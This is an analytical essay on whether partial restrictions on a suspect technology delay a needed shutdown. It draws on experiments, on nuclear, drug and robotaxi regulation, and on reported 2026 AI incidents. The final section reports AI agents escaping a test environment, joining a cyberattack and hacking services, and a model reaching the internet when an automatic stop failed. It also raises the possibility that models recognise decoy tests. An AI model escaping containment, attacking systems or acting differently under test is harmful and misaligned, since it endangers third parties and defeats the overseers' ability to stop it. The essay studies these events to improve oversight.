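The most direct evidence that a mild measure can weaken support for a strong one comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people to imagine they were policymakers. The strong measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The mild one was a nudge, which steers people without forbidding anything or charging them much. Electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out.

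In the earlier experiments, some participants could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later ones, everybody decided on both policies, but some decided on the nudge first. Support for the tax fell every time:

| Group | People | Tax alone or first | With the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sample | 201 | 70% | 55% |
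| Repeat of the same test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Description stressing the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Another costly description | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Nudge first instead of tax first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Three of the seven differences (second, third and last rows) could plausibly be due to chance on their own, but the pooled result is clear. The effect also appeared in retirement policy, where asking people first about a nudge towards retirement saving reduced support for expanding social security from 59% to 41%.

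Hagmann and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that people just dislike adopting two policies at once. When the nudge concerned retirement saving, 44% supported the carbon tax with or without it. The original effect also appeared among public policy graduates, more than half of whom said they had held a job that influenced policy.

This is better evidence of a mistake than the jury experiments provide, because these participants could have chosen both the nudge and the tax, while a juror can return only one verdict. Since the nudge achieves little, adopting it should hardly affect the case for the tax.

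Part of the explanation seems to be that people overrated the nudge, thinking on average that it was at least as effective as the tax. In the final experiment, support for the tax was 72% among participants who first read that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 60% among those who did not. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support for the tax to 73%. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge, which stayed at around 80%.

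For an AI developer, this suggests that whenever people consider a partial step, they should see an estimate of the risk it would leave. This would help correct the overconfidence that caused stalling in the one-shot calculation. But it would work less well for AI than for the nudge, because energy researchers can estimate a nudge's savings much better than a developer can estimate the harm its restriction prevents.

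### When a milder measure doesn't weaken support

Researchers have looked for the same effect with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove carbon dioxide, and critics fear people will see it as an excuse to keep polluting.

The experiments mostly find that people don't settle for the half-measure. Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend money on reducing emissions. Those who had learned about geoengineering contributed more than those who hadn't, apparently because they found it threatening. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax and found no sign that information about geoengineering lowered support.

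Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) got a result closer to Hagmann and colleagues' when they surveyed 984 Americans about technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. They found that reading about some kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for cutting emissions.

These results suggest that the effect depends on whether the measure reassures or alarms people. A green electricity plan sounds painless, while spraying particles into the sky suggests that things have become desperate. Partial steps against an AI might differ in the same way. Extra monitoring could reassure a board that the problem is under control, whereas cutting the AI off from the internet overnight might convince the board that the AI is dangerous.

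Research on spillover, the effect of one environmentally friendly action on the next, also gives little reason to expect a general crowding-out effect. Alexander Maki and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 studies and found that a first action slightly increased people's intentions to do more, but had almost no average effect on what they did or which policies they supported. Effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, so this doesn't contradict the carbon tax experiments.

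Governments sometimes build up from mild measures to strong ones. Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff (2022) studied when G20 countries adopted climate policies. Countries that introduced a carbon price had usually adopted other climate policies first. This may be because the early policies made the carbon price easier to introduce, or just because countries that care about the climate adopt more climate policies of every kind. Either way, the earlier policies did not stop these countries from introducing a carbon price.

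### One action and no more

The psychologist Elke Weber used the term "single action bias" for a tendency to take one protective step and then stop, even when further steps would help. The usual explanation is that worry drives people to act and the first action relieves it. If this happened in an AI company, staff would worry less after the first restriction and investigate with less urgency.

Weber's evidence came from Illinois farmers who were concerned about climate change. They tended to change how they farmed, change how they protected themselves against falling prices, or support government action, but rarely did more than one. James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Weber later reported that Argentine farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to use irrigation or crop insurance.

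These surveys don't show that relief caused the farmers to stop. A farmer who has already stored grain needs insurance less and may also have less money to buy it. A proper test would assign the first action at random, measure worry before and after it, and then offer a second action that was still clearly worthwhile.

Hagmann and colleagues' results are some evidence against the bias. Support for the green nudge averaged 86% whether people decided on the tax before it, after it or at the same time, so agreeing to one policy did not make them unwilling to support the other. But the nudge was popular and nearly free, and a hypothetical vote may not relieve much worry.

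Radiologists show something similar to the single action bias. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues (1990) added an artificial lump to chest X-rays and found that radiologists then missed more of the real abnormalities. Later studies showed that radiologists usually keep looking after they find something, so stopping early does not seem to be the main cause. A safety team that finds one fault in a model could likewise miss a second without deciding to stop looking.

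### Defending the step already taken

After choosing a partial step, managers may also become reluctant to admit that it isn't working. Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment on this problem, known as escalation of commitment. Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive. Some chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Everyone then saw how the chosen division had performed over five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

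When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it an average of about $13 million in further funding, while those who had not picked it gave about $9 million. Responsibility for the choice made much less difference when the division had done well, so the students seem to have been trying to justify their earlier decision.

In a meta-analysis of the research that followed, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) confirmed that people responsible for a decision tend to escalate their commitment to it. Real managers do this as well. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that the banks recognized and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers may simply have wanted to blame their predecessors for the losses and start afresh, but either way, the people who had approved the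 loans were slower to give up on them.

An AI company's executives might defend either their decision to restrict a model or their decision to release it. If they see the restriction as their solution, they may respond to bad news by adding another. If they also approved the release, the restriction lets them avoid admitting that the release was a mistake. In both cases, people who made neither decision would be better placed to judge whether to shut the model down.

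### Would the same happen with an AI?

Most of the people in these experiments were students, consumers or voters making one imaginary choice. The use of students may matter less than it seems, because *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, by Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, found that sample characteristics had little influence on the results, while experimental design had a lot. The 2016 meta-analysis found stronger effects when the options differed in more ways and when people could not compare them in numbers, both of which are true of decisions about a suspect AI.

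The other differences are harder to judge. A shutdown committee would meet repeatedly, so it could correct an early mistake, but it could also become attached to one. Its members would know far more than a shopper, although expertise did not protect the judges or the public policy graduates. They would also be under pressure to keep earning money from the model.

No published experiment appears to have tested how people choose between restricting a suspect AI and shutting it down. The closest work concerns sympathy for robots. Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot after spending time with it. When the robot begged them not to, 13 of 43 left it on. But the participants had no reason to think the robot was dangerous, and they were not offered a partial step.

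A suitable experiment could give people who work in AI safety, engineering or risk management a file of evidence about an invented model. Some would choose between doing nothing and full shutdown, while others could also restrict the model. The file would state the probability of danger and the cost of each option, using the numbers from the one-shot example, so that the researchers would know the right answer:

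| Probability of danger | Best choice without the partial step | Best choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing | Partial step |
| 15% | Full shutdown | Partial step |
| 30% | Full shutdown | Full shutdown |

At 5%, the experiment would show whether a partial step brings action forward. At 15%, restricting the model instead of shutting it down would be the right choice. At 30%, shutdown is best even when people can restrict the model, so if fewer people chose it when offered that option, the drop would be due to stalling. The researchers should also count how many people restricted the model who would otherwise have done nothing, because that mistake does far more harm.

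Participants should earn real money for keeping losses low. Some should also get a bonus for keeping the model in use, to show how much commercial pressure adds to any bias. To test escalation of commitment, everyone could start a second round with the model already restricted. Half would have chosen the restriction themselves, and half would have inherited it from a predecessor. They would all then see the probability rise to 30%.

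The experiment would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support for shutdown from 70% to 60%. Few companies employ that many people who could plausibly make such a decision, so the researchers would probably have to recruit from many companies or give each person several cases to decide.

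## What happened when other industries stopped short of a shutdown?

Regulators of power plants, medicines and vehicles often have to decide whether to shut something down before they know how dangerous it is, and sometimes they choose a milder step instead. Four such decisions are well documented: one about a nuclear reactor in Ohio, two about medicines and one about driverless taxis in San Francisco.

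### The reactor at Davis-Besse

A six-inch-thick steel lid covers the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through it. In 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in its own nozzles. A bad enough crack could let the pressure inside a reactor shoot a nozzle out of the lid. Cooling water would then escape through the hole, and if the backup systems failed, the core would probably melt.

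The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001, or to explain why the reactors were safe without an inspection. Operators had to shut a reactor down to inspect its nozzles. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling anyway.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, sets out what the NRC knew that autumn. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of its own nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. In September, NRC staff judged that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and they later concluded that it probably didn't meet that one either.

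The rules allowed no leakage from this part of a reactor, so a proven leak would have been grounds to close the plant. But the only way to prove a leak was to close the plant and look, which GAO calls a Catch-22. The NRC instead drafted a shutdown order on the ground that the plant might be hazardous. At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked if the company could do anything to persuade it not to issue the order.

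FirstEnergy replied the next day that it would lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle came out, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order.

These measures did little to make the reactor safer in the meantime. One NRC official called them "window dressing", because seven weeks at a slightly lower temperature would hardly slow a crack. The staff did think a dedicated operator would significantly reduce the risk. But after approving the delay, the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had always planned to give the task to an operator who had other duties.

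The plant shut down in February as agreed. In March, FirstEnergy found that the nozzles had cracked and that acid in the leaking water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water there, and it had started to bulge. The plant stayed closed for two years.

The NRC had estimated the extra risk of core damage from seven more weeks of operation at about 1 in 200,000, which was already ten times the limit in its guidance for relaxing a plant's technical rules. The estimate left out corrosion of the lid. The NRC had known since at least 1994 that leaks could corrode the lid, but thought the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. Its inspectors had seen acid deposits at Davis-Besse but had not realized what they meant.

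Davis-Besse is unusually clear evidence of substitution because the NRC had already drafted the shutdown order it gave up. It is harder to say whether the compromise brought the shutdown forward or delayed it. The reactor closed 47 days after the NRC's deadline but 43 days before the date FirstEnergy wanted. The company offered the earlier date only after hearing that the order was ready, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that mild measures work better when a severe one is available. The date is also close to the midpoint between the two sides' positions, which would fit a preference for compromise, though no record shows that anyone chose it for that reason.

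According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the NRC's inspector general found that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of the five findings was partly correct and that the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the agency's files to settle the matter. The NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. In a letter about GAO's draft report, NRC (2004) also questioned whether the report was balanced.

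Without those records, nobody can tell whether the NRC gave too much weight to the company's losses, trusted a bad estimate or just chose a compromise. An AI developer that wants others to be able to judge its decision to restrict a suspect model would need to write down its reasons at the time.

### Troglitazone: a test that doctors could skip

Troglitazone, a pill for type 2 diabetes, went on sale in the United States as Rezulin in March 1997. By the autumn, doctors had reported cases of liver failure. Glaxo Wellcome launched the drug in Britain in October and withdrew it on 1 December.

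The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had much the same reports but left the drug on sale. It changed the label and advised doctors to test patients' blood regularly for liver enzymes, which rise when the liver is damaged. The decisions may have differed more because of how many patients depended on the drug than because of the evidence. It had been available in Britain for two months, so few patients there could have come to depend on it. In the United States, 600,000 people had taken it by the following March, according to *Monitor liver enzymes for Rezulin patients* (1998), which also mentions three known deaths.

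The FDA strengthened its advice several times over the next two years. Many experts found this reassuring. *Rezulin can cause liver failure in diabetics* quoted the chief scientist of the American Diabetes Association, who thought the benefits outweighed the risk "if the recommended testing is followed".

Doctors mostly didn't follow the testing advice. David Graham and colleagues (2001) at the FDA checked the insurance records of 7,603 patients who started the drug at different times. Before the FDA gave any advice on testing, 15% of patients had a liver test before starting treatment, and after four rounds of warnings, 45% did. Patients were also supposed to be tested repeatedly during treatment, but in every period fewer than 5% had received all the recommended tests by their third month on the drug. By 1999 the advice called for 12 tests in the first year, according to the consumer newsletter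 Worst Pills, Best Pills.

A smaller study, *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003), found much the same in the records of a veterans' hospital. Doctors there had tested 40% of troglitazone patients at the start and done all the later tests for 6%. For rosiglitazone, a newer drug of the same type, the figures were 71% and 54%. The schedule on rosiglitazone's label had fewer tests, so it was easier to keep, and doctors had also heard a lot about troglitazone by then.

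More consistent monthly liver testing might not have saved many of the patients who died. In 2003, Graham and other FDA scientists reviewed 94 cases of liver failure linked to the drug. In 19 of them, the patient had gone from a normal liver to irreversible damage within a month, so a monthly test could easily have missed it. The FDA was relying on a precaution that doctors rarely took and that would have left a large risk even if they had.

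The manufacturer withdrew troglitazone in March 2000 at the FDA's request, after reports of 90 cases of liver failure. The FDA's stated reason was that two similar drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, seemed safer. Both had been on sale for less than a year. With these alternatives available, a withdrawal would harm patients much less, so the threshold for it had fallen. Similarly, a developer can more easily shut down a suspect model once it has another to replace it.

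Americans could still get the drug for 27 months after it was withdrawn in Britain. Some of that delay was defensible, because for most of the period patients had no similar alternative, and in March 1999 the FDA's outside advisers voted 11 to 1 to keep the drug available. The delay is hardest to defend after June 1999, when rosiglitazone, a similar drug, went on sale.

### Clozapine: no blood, no drug

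Clozapine treats schizophrenia in patients whom other drugs don't help. In a small share of patients it causes agranulocytosis, a severe shortage of white blood cells that leaves the body unable to fight infection. *Clozapine*, a review of prescribing guidelines, reports 17 early cases in Finland, eight of them fatal. The manufacturer, Sandoz, withdrew the drug in the 1970s.

Clozapine therefore began with something close to a full shutdown, and the partial restriction came later, as a way to bring the drug back into use. In 1989 the FDA approved it on condition that the manufacturer set up a registry. *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998) describes how the registry worked. Patients had a blood test every week, and the pharmacist gave them seven days' supply only after seeing the result. A patient needed a white-cell count above 3,500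 per cubic millimetre to start and above 3,000 to continue. If the count fell below 2,000, the doctor had to stop the drug permanently, and the registry would block any later attempt to restart it.

Registry staff also looked for missing tests and could strike off doctors and pharmacists who ignored the rules. Honigfeld and colleagues put adherence at 97%. Adherence was between 30% and 45% in the 1970s, when testing was up to the doctor.

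Between 1990 and 1994, 99,502 Americans took clozapine, of whom 382 developed agranulocytosis and 12 died of it. Honigfeld and colleagues had expected 995 cases and up to 149 deaths, so the registry appears to have prevented more than 90% of the expected deaths.

The comparison is too generous because it assumes that 1% of patients would have developed the condition without the registry. *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* cites a pooled analysis of over 260,000 patients in various countries that found a rate of 0.4%, almost exactly the registry's own. Honigfeld and colleagues based their estimate of deaths on patients who had developed agranulocytosis from an antidepressant, about 20% of whom died. But 20% of the 995 expected cases is 199 deaths, and their figure of 149 is only 15%. Four of the five authors worked for Novartis, which sold the drug, ran the registry and paid for the research.

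Some later evidence also suggests that testing doesn't prevent the condition. Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues (2025) report in *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* that the condition was equally common in studies from before and after monitoring became compulsory, and that countries with stricter rules don't have fewer cases.

But a blood test can save a patient who already has agranulocytosis, if it detects the condition before an infection sets in. In the 1970s, up to half of patients died when doctors diagnosed it after an infection had started, and none died when a blood test found it first and doctors stopped the drug promptly. Suppose the registry prevented no cases, but 15% of the 382 patients would have died without it. That would have meant 57 deaths instead of the 12 that occurred, so the registry would have saved about 45 lives in five years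 rather than 137. This is still a large effect, although the 15% is little more than a guess.

The clozapine registry rarely refused anyone at the start. *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths* reports that the registry initially denied the drug to 28 patients because of earlier blood problems, then cleared 15 of them after looking at more data. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from the weekly blood tests.

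Enforcement had drawbacks. Clozapine is the most effective drug for these patients and reduces suicide, but Verdoux and colleagues say that only a minority of them receive it, and that countries with stricter monitoring use it less. About 84% of cases of agranulocytosis occur in the first 18 weeks, but European rules still require a monthly blood test for as long as the patient takes the drug, which can be decades.

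The United States ended its compulsory programme in 2025. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), its advisers voted 14 to 1 that doctors and pharmacies no longer needed to record and verify the results through the programme. Most expected doctors to keep testing anyway because it had become normal practice. The programme had also become less strict by then, as exceptions had given 64,208 patients access to the drug although they had not met every safety condition (FDA, 2024). The agency still recommends the tests, but FDA (2025) concludes that warnings on the label are now enough.

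Troglitazone stayed on the market too long under a weak restriction, and clozapine probably stayed under a strong one longer than necessary. Agencies and manufacturers found it easier to leave a restriction in place than to change it. A developer that restricts a model should therefore decide what would justify lifting the restriction and what would justify a shutdown.

### Cruise's halved fleet

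In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge the public for rides in its driverless taxis in San Francisco. A week later, one of the taxis drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine with its lights and siren on. *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (Hull, 2023) reported that the passenger was injured. City emergency crews had already complained dozens of times about Cruise's cars blocking roads.

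California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet until it had finished investigating and the company had taken corrective action, according to Delouya in *GM's Cruise slashed fleet of robotaxis by 50% in San Francisco*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. It defended its record, citing more than 3 million autonomous miles driven in the city, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*.

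Halving Cruise's fleet didn't make the remaining cars safer. With the same software and half the cars, Cruise could expect about half as many crashes a week, each as bad as before. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, calls the cap "a sort of probation" and says Cruise kept expanding under it, with plans to launch in Los Angeles and other cities.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over so quickly because of complaints that they blocked traffic, in which case the fix for that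 problem helped to cause a much worse one.

Cruise kept its cars on the road. The next day, it showed state officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and the officials apparently didn't notice it. Cruise's staff felt they had "dodged a bullet". The DMV later demanded a full copy of the video and began reviewing it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so even this was not quite a full shutdown. Within days, the company grounded its driverless cars everywhere (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

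Most of what outsiders know about these weeks comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024). Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the lawyers could not interview some employees, partly because Cruise had laid off so many people. Koopman also finds the report incomplete in places. But Cruise commissioned the report, so its unflattering account probably doesn't exaggerate the company's failures.

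The August cap could have delayed the October suspension only if the DMV had been ready to suspend Cruise in August had it been unable to halve the fleet. Nothing in the public record suggests that the DMV was ready. It had no equivalent of the NRC's draft order, and the case for suspending a fleet with one injured passenger was much weaker than the case for shutting down a reactor that probably broke the rules.

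The cap may have sped up the suspension a little, because the DMV already had an open investigation. But the DMV's October statement doesn't mention the cap or the August collisions. Koopman thinks the DMV was arguably reacting more to having been misled than to the crash. In that case, Cruise might have kept its permits, at least for a while, if it had been honest about the dragging. The cap probably had little effect on the suspension, though it did reduce the number of driverless cars on the road in the meantime.

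The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it began to review the full video, so half of the delay came from not knowing what had happened. By contrast, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) concludes that the contractors who monitored the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once. A regulator that restricts a company often depends on that company for the evidence it would need to take stronger action, and the company knows this. An AI developer that restricts its own model has a similar problem if the team that runs the model also decides which incidents the safety committee hears about.

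### Enforcement matters more than appearances

The four partial steps look quite different when compared by what people did about them:

| Case | Partial step | Did people carry it out? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Later shutdown date, lower temperature, dedicated operator | The date, yes; the dedicated operator, no | Shutdown seven weeks after the NRC's deadline; severe corrosion found |
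| Troglitazone | Advice to test the liver | Fewer than 5% of patients had every test by the third month | Withdrawal after 90 reported liver failures |
| Clozapine | No drug without a blood test | 97% adherence | 12 deaths in five years among 99,502 patients |
| Cruise | Half the fleet | Cruise accepted the cap | Pedestrian dragged; permits suspended |

The two drugs are the most useful comparison. Both restrictions were equally mild for patients, who had to have regular blood tests. But a doctor who forgot troglitazone's test could still prescribe the drug, whereas a pharmacist could not dispense clozapine without the test result. The clozapine registry's staff also checked its records for missing tests while the drug was on sale, and stepped in when they found any. Graham and colleagues published their figures on troglitazone more than a year after it had left the market.

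This comparison is strong evidence that enforcement raised compliance, but weaker evidence that it saved lives, because the drugs also caused different diseases. White-cell counts usually fall over several weeks, so a weekly test gives good warning, while troglitazone could destroy a liver between two monthly tests. A "no blood, no drug" rule would have got far more troglitazone patients tested, but some of them would still have died.

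How much compliance matters to a decision about shutdown is easy to work out. In the one-shot example, the partial step cost 10 and removed 60% of the harm, and shutdown was the right choice from a probability of 22.5%. Suppose that people carry out the step only some of the time, and that its cost and its benefit both shrink in proportion:

| How often people carry out the step | Harm removed | Shutdown is right from |
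|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 22.5% |
| 97% | 58% | 21.6% |
| 45% | 27% | 13.1% |
| 5% | 3% | 10.3% |

At 5%, the shutdown threshold is almost back to the 10% that applied without a partial step. An organization that assumes everybody complies will still wait for 22.5%. It will believe its restriction is useful, when the only effect has been to raise its own threshold for shutdown.

An AI developer could easily make this mistake. It might tell its engineers to read a suspect model's code before running it, but, as with the advice on troglitazone, a busy engineer could skip this step without anyone knowing. Blocking the code from running until a second person approves it would be closer to how clozapine was handled, though the developer would also need to check the approvals, because people can approve code without reading it. If the developer relies on instructions, it should at least measure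 how often people follow them before treating the restriction as a reason not to shut the model down.

### Dangers the restriction does not cover

The partial steps in these cases also addressed only the danger people already had in mind. At Davis-Besse, the NRC worried about cracks but overlooked corrosion. In San Francisco, the DMV intervened after a collision with a fire engine, but the next serious injury came from a fault in how the cars behaved after hitting a person. The cap reduced the risk from that fault only because it reduced all of the cars' activity.

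Even clozapine's successful registry had this problem. Some of the FDA's advisers thought its emphasis on white blood cells had distracted doctors from other side effects, including inflammation of the heart. Verdoux and colleagues say the same, and note that some of these are deadlier than agranulocytosis.

Closing a reactor or withdrawing a drug protects people even from dangers of its use that nobody has thought of, but a targeted restriction doesn't. Partial steps therefore deserve more suspicion when what is being restricted is poorly understood, as a suspect AI usually is. A developer that catches a model misusing its web access can deal with that misbehaviour by removing the access. But if the model is misaligned in a general way, the same tendency could show up in the code it writes or the advice it gives. A limit on the model's total use, like the cap on Cruise's fleet, would make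 these problems less frequent but wouldn't eliminate them.

### The cases nobody investigates

People studied three of these four cases because something had gone badly wrong. Congress probably would not have asked its auditors to examine a seven-week delay if there had been no hole in the lid. NRC officials told GAO that they made about 1,500 licensing decisions a year by the same process. Presumably many of those were reasonable compromises that ended without incident, and nobody studied them in the same detail.

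Published reports can greatly overstate how often partial steps fail, because investigators examine disasters far more often than other cases. If 20 of 1,000 partial steps ended in disaster, and investigators examined all 20 but only one in a hundred of the rest, or about ten, then two-thirds of the partial steps in the published reports would be failures. The true failure rate would be 2%.

Clozapine is an exception because the registry followed every patient and the manufacturer was keen to publish a success. This creates a bias in the other direction, since a company whose restriction had worked badly would have been less eager to publish the results.

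Unnecessary shutdowns are also easy to miss. When a regulator withdraws a drug that was safe enough to keep, the patients who would have benefited rarely find out. Clozapine's first withdrawal is a rare case in which the loss became visible, because the drug came back and proved better than the alternatives for some patients.

Investigators also knew the outcome when they judged the decision. The corrosion makes the NRC's decision look reckless, but the officials who made it didn't know about the corrosion, although part of the case against them is that they should have. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had documented so little. The better criticisms of the NRC would hold even if the lid had been sound. It accepted a risk above its own limits, and it didn't check whether the company would dedicate an operator.

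A fairer test would follow every case in which a regulator took a partial step. Karen Lasser and colleagues (2002) did something like this for medicines. Of 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received a new "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American label, and 16 were withdrawn for safety reasons. In total, 56 drugs were in at least one of these groups, so five were in both. About one in nine of the drugs with a new warning was also withdrawn, and 11 of the 16 withdrawn drugs had not received a new black box warning.

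For most drugs, then, a serious warning was the last step and did not lead to withdrawal. This could be because the warnings usually worked or because regulators usually stalled. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the other 40 drugs did more harm than good while they stayed on sale. Bank supervision offers better evidence, because supervisors restrict and close enough institutions for researchers to compare what happened under different rules.

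## What happened when AI models were partly restricted in 2026?

AI developers have restricted suspect models far less often than supervisors have restricted banks. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which paused parts of its research several times between July and October 2026. Some of these pauses followed incidents in which its models took serious actions that nobody had asked for. A second incident, in September, tested whether the company would go further than it had after the first. The US government also restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, for a different reason.

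### The first pauses

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name.

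OpenAI first paused any research run of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, explains how the company resumed this work. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way to execute code. It then reviewed its workloads (individual research jobs) one at a time to decide whether each could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Each workload therefore stayed off until someone had cleared it, much as a clozapine patient got no pills until the pharmacist had seen a blood test.

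In late July OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. OpenAI used the two weeks to make its research environments more secure, test them for weaknesses by attacking them, and monitor more runs.

In a separate case, after a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. A model has this level of ability if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.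 Work that met them continued under monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, and reported that OpenAI still meant to release Astra eventually.

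When OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products were continuing. OpenAI said it slowed down because it needed time to make sure its safeguards stayed ahead of the risks. It said this had caused great cost and delay to its most advanced research. The new monitoring, for instance, uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

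OpenAI also had a reason not to stop everything, because it wanted to use the smaller runs to see how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked before it started the largest one. It moved its safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, which fits this reasoning.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement of 1 September. By then the company believed that Astra did have critical hacking ability, but it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that month, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

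OpenAI loosened its restrictions on Astra after the evidence about the model's abilities became more worrying. This can be reasonable, because the expected harm also depends on what a model tends to do and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI had built a test with decoy targets, modelled on the July breach. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never targeted them. The result is encouraging unless Astra recognized the decoys as a test, which is a real possibility with recent models.

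### An automatic stop that failed

On 20 September another OpenAI model got outside its test environment and reached the internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes later, and a staff member acknowledged it within another three, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but staff had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss the most serious alerts or pause the work.

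The model therefore had about 160 minutes of access instead of 12. A stop that fails occasionally can still greatly increase the risk. If the automatic stop worked nine times in ten and each failure gave the model access for as long as this one did, the average would be 27 minutes, more than double what the company was counting on. One failure isn't enough to estimate how often the stop fails.

OpenAI's monitoring had worked, and a person knew about the problem within 15 minutes, so weak evidence had little to do with the delay. Staff may be slower to check whether a run has stopped when they expect it to stop by itself, which could explain the delay. In that case, an automatic control could delay the manual step it was meant to replace.

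This should have been one of the easiest AIs to stop, since it was a single training run inside the company and no customer depended on it. Stan reports that experts expect much more trouble with large models in public use, which run in data centres around the world designed to keep working when one part fails. Two days before the incident, California's governor had told state officials to promote a kill switch for advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks may matter more than the switch. A developer can trigger its automatic stop on purpose every few weeks and time how long the model takes to stop.

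The access was limited, and OpenAI reported no attack like the one in July. But Kahn notes that the extent of the September problem is unclear. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this.

### What stopped and what stayed in service

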